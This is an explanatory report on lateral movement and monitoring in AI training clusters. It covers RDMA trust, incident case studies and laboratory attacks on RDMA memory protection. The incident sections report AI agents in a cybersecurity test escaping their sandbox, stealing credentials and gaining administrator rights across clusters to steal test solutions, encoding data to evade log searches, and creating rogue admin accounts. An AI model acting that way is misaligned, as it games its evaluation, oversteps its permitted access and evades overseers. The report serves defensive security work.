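# Lateral movement and monitoring inside AI clusters after a first machine is compromised

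## What connects the machines in an AI cluster, and what do they take on trust?

An AI cluster is a group of servers that work together as one large computer to train or run AI models. Each server, or node, usually holds several accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of machine learning. Fast networks connect thousands of these accelerators. Engineers took much of the design from supercomputers, including the practice of letting machines inside the cluster act on each other's requests with little checking of who sent them. This saves time on every exchange, but it also means that an intruder who controls one node, or an employee who misuses one, may be able to read data or run programs on many others. That data may include a model that is very valuable to a competitor or a foreign state. How far such a person can get depends heavily on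 how the machines are connected and what each one accepts without checking.

A foothold is the first machine, account or container (a packaged program with its own walled-off view of the system) that an attacker controls. Lateral movement means going from that foothold to other machines or accounts in the same environment. A foothold's reach is the set of machines and data the attacker can act on from it. Reach can be wide even without lateral movement. For example, if a compromised machine can read a shared file system, the attacker can copy the files without taking over a second machine.

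### A training job on the cluster

Large models need many accelerators because no single one has enough memory or speed. A model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes up about 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, according to the tutorial *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Training often needs four to ten times that much memory, because the accelerators must also hold intermediate results and the bookkeeping of the training method.

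A job begins when a user logs in and submits it to a scheduler, the program that decides which nodes run which work. Slurm is the usual scheduler on clusters in the supercomputing tradition, while Kubernetes, which manages containers, has spread with cloud computing. The scheduler starts the user's program on the chosen nodes, and each node reads its part of the training data from storage. The accelerators then make predictions, measure the error and compute gradients, which contain one number for each parameter indicating which way to adjust it.

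In the simplest arrangement for training, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and works on different data, so the accelerators must combine their gradients before any copy can be updated. They do this with an operation called AllReduce, which adds up numbers from every accelerator and returns the total to all of them. In an example by Avesani and colleagues, with a model of 128 million parameters on eight GPUs, each GPU takes part in an exchange of about 256 MB per update. If a model is too large for one accelerator, engineers may assign successive layers to different accelerators, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. They may also divide the work inside each layer, which typically takes two AllReduce operations per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Dividing layers this way creates such frequent traffic that it belongs on scale-up links,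 the short connections such as NVLink that join accelerators within a server or rack. Traffic between more distant nodes crosses the fabric, the high-speed network of switches and network cards that spans the cluster.

From time to time the job also saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to storage so that it can resume after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that any one failure can halt a run of several weeks. A checkpoint also matters to an intruder because it gathers in one place a model that the accelerators hold only in pieces.

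The workers run in step, so a few slow ones can delay the entire job. A security check that delays one node may also delay every node waiting for its result. This explains much of the reluctance to put checks inside the fabric.

### Four networks and four zones

Oracle, which rents out AI clusters as a cloud service, separates three networks in them. The front-end network leads to storage, to other cloud services and in some cases to the internet. The back-end network is the fabric, which carries traffic between nodes. The accelerator interconnect is the set of scale-up links, which let one accelerator load from and store to another's memory almost as if it were its own.

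Administrators use a fourth network. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to supercomputers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a dedicated management network for controlling and configuring nodes remotely. On each server, it connects to a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that works independently of the server's operating system. An administrator can use the BMC to restart a frozen machine, change its start-up settings or install new firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The same clusters usually also have a slower internal Ethernet for maintenance traffic between the compute nodes and the servers that manage them.

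Clusters differ in where they attach storage. Oracle places it behind the front-end network, but Guo and colleagues report that fast file systems may sit directly on the high-performance network. In the second arrangement, an intruder could reach the checkpoints through the same network that carries gradients.

NIST sorts the same equipment by function, into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the nodes and the networks that join them.
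- The data storage zone contains the file systems with training data, intermediate results and finished models.
- The access zone is where users and administrators log in and where data enters and leaves. In the 2024 guide it is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- The management zone runs the scheduler, the configuration and identity services, and the logs.

In a NIST draft of July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson apply the supercomputer zone model to AI data centres. Unlike on a supercomputer, the access zone also hosts a gateway that receives requests from the AI model's users. Storage may also draw on outside datasets or share models with outside parties. The management zone therefore has more to monitor.

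Zones and separate networks restrict movement, and Guo and colleagues recommend using several physical networks for access control, with only the relevant machines on each. But a compute node needs to be on nearly all of them. It has adapters on the fabric, accelerators on the scale-up links, connections to storage and the scheduler, and a BMC on the management network. An attacker who controls the node therefore starts where these networks meet. The zones are also not fully separate. The 2024 guide acknowledges that administrative privileges over storage cannot be effectively separated from those over the computers it supports.

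### How one machine reads another's memory

Most traffic on the fabric uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network adapter read or write another machine's memory with little or no work by that other machine's processor. InfiniBand carries RDMA on its own kind of network, and RoCE carries it over Ethernet.

The receiving program registers a stretch of its memory with the adapter, which produces a key, and the program gives that key to its partners. To transfer data, a partner places a request in a queue that its own adapter reads directly. *RDMACell* (2026), a paper on balancing RDMA traffic in training clusters, describes this step as bypassing the operating system. The partner's adapter sends the request across the fabric with the key and a memory address, and the adapter at the other end carries out the read or write. With GPUDirect RDMA, the memory can be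 an accelerator's.

Engineers call this kernel bypass. In ordinary networking, data passes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can filter, record or block it. Kernel bypass removes both the delay this causes and these controls. Guo and colleagues note that kernel protections, such as the access rules of Security-Enhanced Linux, no longer apply to memory access of this kind. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) adds that kernel bypass rules out the usual encryption by TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and that this tends to confine RDMA to use within a cluster, although some adapters now encrypt in hardware.

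### What each part accepts, and on what evidence

Implicit trust means accepting a request because it comes from inside the cluster, without checking who sent it. Most systems require something more from the sender, so it is useful for an assessor to ask whether an intruder on a node would already have it.

| Part of the cluster | What it accepts | From whom | Evidence of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
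| Fabric | Reads and writes of registered memory | Adapters in the same partition (a group that the fabric allows to talk to one another) | A valid key and memory address; on InfiniBand, a hardware identifier decides who belongs to the partition |
| Scale-up links | Direct loads and stores in accelerator memory | Accelerators on the same links, within a server or a few servers | Apparently the connection itself |
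| Storage | Reading, changing and deleting files | Nodes that have mounted the file system | The user's identity as the requesting node's operating system gives it |
| Scheduler | Jobs, which it then starts on the user's behalf | Users on nodes inside the cluster's perimeter | A position inside the perimeter, after a login in the access zone |
| Management network | Commands to restart, reconfigure or reinstall a server | Administrators | Admission to a separate network, often through a guarded gateway with its own login |

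Some rows have stronger evidence than others. The rows on storage, the scheduler and the management network rely on Guo and colleagues, who describe common practice on supercomputers, and individual AI clusters may be stricter. The row on scale-up links is partly inference. Oracle describes memory access over these links but doesn't mention any way for accelerators to identify each other, and NVLink is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect little of what passes over it.

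According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), anyone on the fabric with a valid key and the matching address can read or write remotely without any higher-level authentication. The paper considers this suitable for "trusted HPC clusters" (high-performance computing) but risky in public clouds. The partition is a real second barrier, but on InfiniBand it depends on a 64-bit identifier in the adapter. Oracle found that a user with root, meaning full control of a machine's operating system, can change that identifier.

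Storage has a similar weakness. The file servers rely on each client node to enforce permissions, so an attacker who controls a node's operating system can impersonate any user. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue system able to mount a file system will have complete control of all the data in it, can forge packets on the high-speed network, and may gain privileges in other zones. In both cases the requesting machine supplies the evidence of its own identity, which is reliable only while that machine is uncompromised.

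The scheduler and the management network are different, because a person has to log in somewhere before using them. They add to the risk because a scheduler starts programs in the name of every user, and a BMC can replace the operating system under a running server. According to the 2024 guide, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on all systems in the cluster's zones, "depending on configuration". An assessor therefore has to establish the reach of a single compromised node cluster by cluster.

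### Where the assumption came from

Supercomputers have long had many users but typically one administrator, such as a university or national laboratory, which owned the machine, controlled the software on every node and decided who could log in. Oracle describes the setting InfiniBand was designed for as "multi-user but not adversarial", inside a single trusted administrative domain. Accordingly, the subnet manager, the controller that discovers an InfiniBand network and configures its switches and adapters, sits on the network it manages and has to exchange messages with every adapter to work.

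The users' priorities had the same effect. Guo and colleagues write that researchers on these machines may value security only as long as it does not slow them down. Most systems devote their resources to performance and have little left for security tools. Often the only barriers between users are file permissions and the operating system that enforces them.

The evidence in the table is fairly sound if only administrators have root, they control the operating system on each node, and the access zone admits only known people. Under those conditions, the identifiers are the true ones and the operating systems report the right users, so checking every request again inside the fabric would slow the cluster and gain little. Even then, a single flaw that turns an ordinary account into root removes most of the barriers at once, so the 2024 guide treats such flaws as particularly damaging on a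 supercomputer. A laboratory with a small, well-known group of users and prompt software updates might reasonably accept that risk. It is much harder to justify for a cluster that holds a valuable model and runs code from many sources.

### What weakens it

The most direct challenge comes from cloud companies that rent out whole servers. A tenant, meaning a customer or team whose jobs share the cluster with those of others, may then have root on its nodes under its contract, without having to break in. Oracle concluded that it had to treat customers' machines as possible sources of forged identities, attempts to overwhelm the network and messages that imitate the subnet manager, and it added controls against each. Oracle is describing its own product, but it has little reason to invent the admission that InfiniBand did not provide enough protection by default.

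Third-party code also weakens the assumption, because it can turn a legitimate job into a foothold. Even ordinary research software relies on a lot of it; Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 dependencies. In December 2022 attackers targeted PyTorch, a framework that many AI developers use, through a malicious dependency named torchtriton. Guo and Tomlinson cite that case and also NullBulge, a criminal group that poisoned code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub in 2024. Developers also use pre-trained models and datasets from outside because making their own is expensive. Code brought in this way runs on the compute nodes, past any controls in the access zone, with the permissions of the researcher who started the job.

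Insiders also don't need to break in. An employee, contractor or administrator may already have accounts that an outside attacker would need weeks to obtain, and the fast networks used for training would work equally well for theft. Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents as insiders because they can act autonomously. An agent that writes and runs code does so on a real machine with real permissions, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that shares hardware with other work. If the isolation fails, the agent is in the same position as any other program with a foothold, whether it is following an attacker's instructions or misbehaving on its own.

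The perimeter has also become less clear because some developers now train one model across several data centres. Microsoft, for instance, links sites with dedicated fibre so that they can work together almost in real time. An attacker could intercept or alter traffic on these links where they run outside the buildings.

These changes call for different remedies. A tenant with root can forge evidence of identity, and better evidence would help against that. A poisoned library or a dishonest employee doesn't need to forge anything, because the account is genuine and the request looks like many others from the same account. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, a design rule that requires authentication and authorisation for every request, wherever it comes from. When the account is genuine, nearly all the protection has to come from authorisation, by limiting what each account may do as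 narrowly as possible.

### An example cluster

A hypothetical cluster has 1,024 nodes, each with 8 accelerators and 8 network adapters of 400 Gb/s, and holds a 1 TB model (about 500 billion parameters at two bytes each). One adapter can carry at most 50 GB per second, so the whole model could pass through it in 20 seconds, or through all eight adapters of one node in 2.5 seconds. Real transfers would take longer, perhaps much longer if the storage could not deliver the data at that rate, but these figures give the order of magnitude.

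Avesani and colleagues estimate that training this model would take 4 to 10 TB of accelerator memory. With 100 GB per accelerator, a single working copy would occupy 40 to 100 accelerators, or roughly 5 to 13 nodes. An intruder on one node would therefore find between a thirteenth and a fifth of the model in that node's accelerators at any moment. Whether the intruder can reach the rest depends partly on how the developers split the model, which they chose for efficiency. If they gave each node its own layers, a node never needs the other layers. In fully sharded data parallelism, every accelerator stores a slice of the parameters and fetches the missing ones before it computes, so the whole model passes through every node, piece by piece, during normal training.

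The complete checkpoint is in storage, and any node that can mount the file system may be able to read it. Copying it would not create enough traffic to stand out. The gradients for one update, at two bytes each, also total about 1 TB, and a node's share of that is about 77 to 200 GB. Stealing the entire model would therefore add about as much traffic at that node as 5 to 13 ordinary updates.

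## How have real intruders moved through clusters?

An intruder on one node of that example cluster could try to move through the fabric, the shared storage, the scheduler or the management network. The few reports of real intrusions give some idea of which routes attackers choose. They cover AI companies' servers, university supercomputers, and AI clusters whose owners had left a control interface open to the internet. The intruders moved with credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity) or through the software that hands out work to machines. None of the reports describes movement over RDMA, but that is weaker evidence of the fabric's safety than it may seem.

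### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into data-processing machines at Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and reached several internal clusters in less than a day. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, and they escaped the isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in the service that supplied it with software packages. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, which they had inferred Hugging Face might host.

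Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved. It published a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI later published its own technical report.

The foothold was a worker, a program that automatically processes the datasets users upload. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made the worker return files from its own machine, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Later that day the agents used another weakness in the same pipeline to run their first commands on that machine, and by OpenAI's count they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

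Each worker ran in a container under Kubernetes. An agent used one worker's Kubernetes credentials to get into a more privileged container, and from there gained root on the underlying server. The agents then collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and clusters. The most powerful credential belonged to a shared connector that managed access to the clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a setup error had given the connector's account full administrator rights, so its credential gave access to several internal clusters. The agents also took a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue valid tokens. They took another key to the company's VPN, a private network for its own machines, and reached 181 devices through it. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one container to administrative access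 across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Most of these systems checked who was making a request, but the agents passed the checks because they had valid credentials. For example, Hugging Face's VPN protected its code repositories at the network level, and the agents got past it by enrolling an outside machine they controlled. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials.

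Accounts differ on how far the connector's credential reached. According to noze's summary of the timeline, it gave administrator rights on several clusters. OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, at least partly read-only, and a privileged container in another. Hugging Face may have counted what the credential allowed, while OpenAI may have counted what the agents did with it. What the credential allowed matters more for assessing reach, because another intruder might have used all of that access.

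Hugging Face's replay of the timeline contains 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. This total includes what the agents did on outside machines before they entered the company's systems on 11 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside. According to noze's daily totals, at most 12,699 actions fall on the days when the agents were inside, including 7,677 on 11 July.

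Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, added that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service as a trial run, which tests whether the request would work without carrying it out. A human team could have tried the same routes but would probably have needed much longer to get through so many failures. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, saying that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders.

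### Why Hugging Face was slow to notice

According to the company's disclosure, a language model sorted security alerts, and the connections between them revealed the intrusion. According to the later timeline, as noze reports it, several security tools, including the central logging system, produced signals during the attack, but the company did not connect them in time or raise the alerts to the right level of severity. Both accounts could be true if the company made the connections late.

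The agents entered on a Saturday. Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day. The company wrote that Thursday that it had detected them earlier in the week. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

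Investigators also could not read all the evidence in the logs at first, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. They used language models for the analysis and finished in hours what would usually take days. The first models they tried, hosted by other companies, refused the work because safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

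### What the Hugging Face evidence leaves out

Hugging Face reconstructed the actions by matching the agents' logs, which it recovered from an outside machine, with logs from its platform. Anything that left no trace in either set of logs is missing from the reconstruction. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article from a threat-intelligence team, offers a partial check from a separate source. The team retrieved 510 files that the agents had stored in two public repositories, but these cover only about eight and a half hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign. Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, mostly for 7 to 13 July. Neither is an independent forensic examination of Hugging Face's systems, and noze listed such an examination as still missing when it wrote.

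The main facts are still well supported. The victim and the operator of the agents worked from different logs but agree on the foothold, the stolen credentials and the movement between clusters. Hugging Face also had little reason to invent a set-up error that made the company look careless.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets containing test solutions, but it found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code too, which set off an automated process, but the change never became part of the company's software.

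### OpenAI's own infrastructure, July 2026

OpenAI also describes a separate intrusion into its own research infrastructure. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to gain root on the node beneath their container, and from there they could move through the connected environment. In another test run that day, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage, where it remained after those agents were shut down. They used the key to make themselves administrators of the package service again, then used that access to reach a Kubernetes cluster, where they gained administrator rights. During the same run, they also gained access to tokens for the services that manage secrets and identities.

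An alert about unusual identity-related requests led OpenAI to investigate on the same day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. There had been earlier warnings, including one on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Their judgement is understandable, since such a test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, but it shows that a legitimate job can hide an intrusion even from people who are investigating the activity.

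### European supercomputers, May 2020

In May 2020, research centres in several countries took their supercomputers offline. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), by the Spanish public cybersecurity agency INCIBE, reports that nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres were affected in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. The attackers got in with stolen credentials for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine.

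The best first-hand account is *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* by Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath. Researchers often have accounts at several centres and move data and jobs between them, using SSH keys to avoid typing passwords. A private key on one machine gives access to accounts on others, and its creator may leave it without a passphrase. SSH also keeps a list of the systems each user has logged in to, so an intruder in a researcher's account may find both a usable key and a list of places to try it. Administrators of the other systems can't tell whether the key has a passphrase or which machine it is on, so Bath's security depended partly on centres it did not control.

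The intruders took advantage of this. Davenport reports strong evidence that they were in Germany before they reached Britain. They probably entered Britain through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, and they came to Bath from other centres where Bath's users had accounts. The incident team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research data centres, described similar behaviour in two attacks it analysed. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the team as saying the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials".

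Bath learned of the problem on 11 May, when its cluster manager forwarded an email about ARCHER. The next day staff found one account with access from outside, but by that evening they had seen no sign that anyone had gained root. On 13 May they concluded that the intruders had compromised the cluster, and took it offline. Bath later treated 3 May as the start of the attack, so the intruders may have had up to nine days before staff began to investigate. The warning had passed slowly from the German research centre at Jülich to the supercomputer manufacturer Cray in Germany, then to Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER. A British technical group shared the details, and some university centres outside it fared much worse than Bath.

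How the intruders moved inside each cluster is much less clear. Another centre reported that its intruder had gained root access and left behind what was probably a tool for altering logs. The flaw that gave root access seems to have been new at the time. Bath had not identified it when the cluster returned to service on 22 May, and Davenport says people without access to classified information still don't know what it was.

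The motive is uncertain too. The EGI team reported that the attackers were using the processors to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. The University of Edinburgh rejected that explanation for ARCHER, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), and Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. More than one group may have been involved, since WeLiveSecurity (2020) notes that even the two incidents in EGI's analysis may not have been related. Bath found no evidence that the intruders had taken data, and none that they hadn't. The case is strong evidence that intruders moved between centres, probably using SSH keys, but it reveals almost nothing about movement between the nodes of one machine.

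### ShadowRay, 2023 to 2025

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines. Its job interface runs any program it receives without checking whether the sender has permission. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this a feature because users are supposed to run Ray only on a protected network. But many users left the interface open to the internet, so anyone who found it could run programs on their clusters.

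Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported in March 2024 that attackers had broken into hundreds of exposed Ray clusters, in a campaign the company named ShadowRay. Most of the clusters were running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the attackers remote control. The machines also held SSH keys that could open further machines, and credentials for databases, cloud accounts, Kubernetes and other services. Job histories showed that the attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. Oligo established that the attackers could have taken most of the other credentials, but not that they used them to reach other systems.

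MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The evidence for the start date is indirect. Oligo found that an internet address connected with the attack had been accepting connections since 5 September, but the earliest miner it noticed dated from 21 February. The attackers may have controlled some clusters for about seven months and others for perhaps only a few weeks.

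A second campaign shows lateral movement more clearly. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, describes different attackers who entered through the same interface and then used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every working node. Each node accepted the program because it came from the scheduler, as legitimate work does, so the attackers did not need to steal a credential or find a flaw in a second machine.

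Lumelsky and Elbaz noticed the campaign in early November 2025, when they took another look at Ray after finding it on customers' systems. The campaign may have started in September 2024. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use, although a hidden miner was occupying 23.9 GB of GPU memory. The attackers also sometimes left processing capacity free to avoid attention, but several other clusters were running at 99% of their processor capacity, which an owner who watched the load would probably have noticed.

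Oligo sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. It reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but that count includes decoys, and Oligo confirmed only that some of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised. Its account of how the attackers got in is more reliable, because Ray's maintainers agree that the interface works as Oligo describes and dispute only whether to call it a flaw.

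### What carried the movement

| Intrusion | What carried the intruder onward | Time before anyone responded | What drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Credentials from workers, nodes and clusters | About 2 days | The company's own monitoring |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | In one test run, root on a node; in another, a signing key left by earlier agents, then Kubernetes administrator rights and cloud credentials | Less than a day | The company's own monitoring |
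| University of Bath, 2020 | Probably SSH keys between centres; unknown inside the cluster | Up to 9 days | A warning about another centre |
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Ray's job interface | Up to about 7 months | Outside researchers |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2024–25 | Ray's scheduler | Possibly 14 months | Outside researchers |

The intruders in these reports moved almost entirely by using credentials and orchestration software, which assigns and manages work across machines. Both are convenient for an attacker because a credential works anywhere its owner could use it, and a scheduler is already connected to all the nodes and allowed to start programs on them. Researchers have demonstrated more elaborate attacks on schedulers and containers, but the attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 needed only ordinary features.

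The remedies differ. At Hugging Face, narrower rights for the connector's account would have stopped one stolen credential from giving access to several clusters. The company has also tightened the rules on which workloads its clusters accept. With Ray, the first step is to keep strangers away from the job interface and check who submits each job. Limits on what each user's jobs may do come next, because they do little until the system can tell users apart.

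### Why the missing RDMA case is weak evidence

An intruder who read another node's memory over RDMA would leave few traces in the kinds of records these investigators used: login records, job histories, requests to cloud services and the attackers' own logs. An RDMA read bypasses the target machine's operating system, so ordinary security software there would have nothing to record. The attacker's own logs might show the read, as the agents' logs helped to show the movement at Hugging Face, but victims rarely recover such logs.

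Finding no record of an activity is strong evidence against it only if monitoring would probably have recorded it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor believes there is a 10% chance that an intruder used RDMA. If monitoring would catch it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If monitoring would catch it only one time in twenty, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9.5%, so a lack of records from a poorly monitored network should hardly change anyone's mind. At Hugging Face, the agents read one of the company's internal databases, and noze reports that network records ruled out a bulk copy. The lack of a record was good evidence in that case because a large transfer would have appeared in the network records.

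The cases are also a poor sample of the clusters where RDMA matters most. The workers at Hugging Face were processing datasets, and there is no evidence in these accounts that they were on a training fabric. Ray distributes jobs in software, so ShadowRay 2.0 did not depend on the kind of network between the nodes. The 2020 supercomputers are the closest match, since Davenport describes such machines as groups of computers joined by InfiniBand. But it is unknown how the intruders gained root there, and they probably had a tool for altering logs. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported at the time that none of the affected organisations had published details.

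The attackers had little need for RDMA anyway. Miners want processors, which they can get through a scheduler, and the agents at Hugging Face were looking for files, which they could open with credentials. None of these reports describes an attempt to copy a model from accelerator memory, where reading over the fabric might be the most direct route. Intruders would have more reason to try RDMA if they wanted to do that, or if they found the credentials and schedulers well protected. Whether it would work depends on how RDMA protects memory when one of the machines is hostile, which we can't learn from incident reports.

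## Does RDMA protect memory when one machine is hostile?

The receiving adapter applies RDMA's access controls to every request. But laboratory studies since 2019 have found that these controls depend heavily on the machines involved being trustworthy. They are fairly good at catching errors and at keeping out a machine that has no connection to the victim, but much weaker against a machine in the same job or an attacker who can forge another machine's packets.

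### A legitimate remote write

Suppose that worker A in a training job needs to place 64 MB of gradients in the memory of worker B, on another node. B's program first prepares to receive them:

1. B creates a protection domain, which groups connections with the memory they may use.
2. B registers the 64 MB buffer with its adapter. The registered stretch is a memory region. The adapter issues a remote key for it, a 32-bit number that other machines must quote to use the region, and B chooses whether they may read it, write to it or both.
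3. B creates a queue pair, which is its end of the connection and consists of a queue for sending and a queue for receiving. A creates one too, and each has a 24-bit number.
4. The two programs exchange the details of the connection. Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, show this exchange running over an ordinary TCP connection. It includes the queue pair numbers, the network addresses and the starting packet sequence numbers, which count the packets on a connection. B also sends the buffer's memory address and its remote key.
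5. A's adapter sends the gradients with the key and the memory address.

*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes the checks that B's adapter then makes before accepting the request. The adapter first verifies the checksums, then looks for an open connection that matches both the queue pair number and the sender's network address. Next, it compares the packet sequence number with its own counter. For a remote read or write, it also checks that this connection may use the memory region the key belongs to. If everything matches, the adapter writes the data straight into memory. B's processor takes no part, and B's program may not know that anything has arrived until A notifies it.

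These checks stop many accidents, such as a write to the wrong address or a packet that arrives twice, but most do little to verify who sent the request. Anyone who can compose a packet can compute its checksums, and the sequence number exists to keep packets in order. The remote key is the closest thing to a secret in the request. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) built an adapter that drops any packet whose sequence number isn't the expected one, but they consider sequence checks and remote keys insufficient for security, even together.

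### A key that works for any holder

The remote key is a bearer token, meaning it works for whoever presents it. B's adapter keeps no record of who was supposed to receive the key. If A passes the key and the address to a third worker, C, and C has a connection in the same protection domain, the adapter will serve C just as it would serve A.

Separate protection domains can limit the damage. If B puts its connection to C in a different domain from the buffer, C's request fails even with the right key. But this takes extra work, so a program with many peers may put all its connections in one domain. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), the main study of the subject, lists this as one of ten weaknesses.

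The key is also exposed to anyone who can read the traffic. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still describes RDMA as lacking built-in encryption, so a compromised switch on the path could collect keys and addresses along with the data. Inavolu and Hasan give the example of a trained model running across servers, where one server sends another the intermediate results of a user's prompt unencrypted.

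B can cancel a key by withdrawing the registration, but connections in these systems tend to be long-lived, and programs have reason to keep their memory regions registered because registering them takes time. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests short-lived keys that cover only the memory a transfer needs, so a stolen key would work for less time and expose less memory.

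### Who the attacker is

Taranov (2021) counted four attacker models in *ReDMArk*. Three attacker positions are enough to separate most of the published findings, but discussions of RDMA security often conflate them.

A peer already takes part in the victim's job or uses the same server. It has a working connection to the victim and the keys and addresses for the memory the victim chose to share. An intruder who compromises any node in a training job immediately becomes such a peer.

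Another tenant has machines or containers on the same fabric but no connection to the victim's programs. It may share a physical adapter with the victim, or only the switches between them. The tenant's packets may not reach the victim, depending on how the operator has set up partitions.

An attacker can inject packets that the victim's adapter accepts as coming from another sender. This normally requires root access on a node, because an ordinary user can't change a machine's network address, but Taranov and colleagues found an important exception.

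An attacker may hold more than one of these positions from a single machine. An intruder with root on a training node is a peer of the other nodes in the job and may also be able to inject packets into other jobs' connections. A customer who rents a whole server also has root, but may have no peers beyond their own machines.

### What a peer can learn or reach

*Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019), the first detailed attack study, examined what one client can learn about another when both can read a server's memory over RDMA. The server's network adapter caches recently used records about connections and memory, and has to fetch other records from the server's main memory. A request is therefore slightly faster if someone has recently used the same part of memory. By timing its own requests, a client on a separate machine could tell whether another client had read a particular 4 KB page.

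The attacker guessed correctly 97% of the time in a test where chance would give 50%, and one measurement took as little as 57 microseconds. The attack worked on four kinds of adapter, in a laboratory and in a public cloud, and against Crail, a real data store that uses RDMA. But the attacker learned only which data the victim used, and could already read the contents as a legitimate client. In an AI cluster, this could reveal something about which stored records another user is working with, but it wouldn't help anyone steal a model.

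*ReDMArk* found a more serious problem: a peer might be able to predict keys it had never received. The weaknesses Taranov and Rothenberger list include poor randomness in the keys, a generator that started from the same state each time, and a single generator shared by different users of an adapter. Programs also tended to place memory regions one after another, so a peer that knew the address of one region could guess the address of the next. Rothenberger and colleagues reported unauthorised memory access as a result.

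Predictability matters so much because each wrong guess delays the attacker. On a reliable connection, a request with an invalid key normally ends the connection, and the attacker has to set up another. Suppose each attempt takes one millisecond (an invented figure) and the attacker already knows the address. A random 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, so finding it would take about 25 days on average, and the victim could notice a connection breaking every millisecond. If the attacker can narrow the key down to 1,000 candidates, the average falls to half a second.

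A peer in a fully sharded training job may not need to predict keys, because the whole model passes through its own node anyway. Predictable keys are more dangerous on a server that holds data for people who should not see each other's work, such as a storage server or a service that keeps intermediate results for many customers. An attacker can get a legitimate connection to such a server much more easily than permission to read everything on it.

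### What a tenant can do without a connection

The newer studies mostly concern tenants who share a network adapter, and they show that one tenant can disrupt another's work. *Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) tested two servers with BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network card with its own processors. Each container had its own virtual share of the card. A hostile container that obeyed all the protocol's rules used up resources inside the card, which cut a neighbour's bandwidth from 26.61 to 1.64 Gb/s. Latency, the time a request takes, rose by up to 1,117 times.

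*MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2023 attack of this kind on ConnectX-6, an ordinary NVIDIA adapter. The victim's bandwidth fell from 91.5 to 3.3 Gb/s after a neighbour created 100 queue pairs. The link was carrying only about 38 Gb/s in total, so congestion could not explain the drop. The adapter has only about 2 MB of internal memory for connection state, and the state of the neighbour's queue pairs pushed out the victim's.

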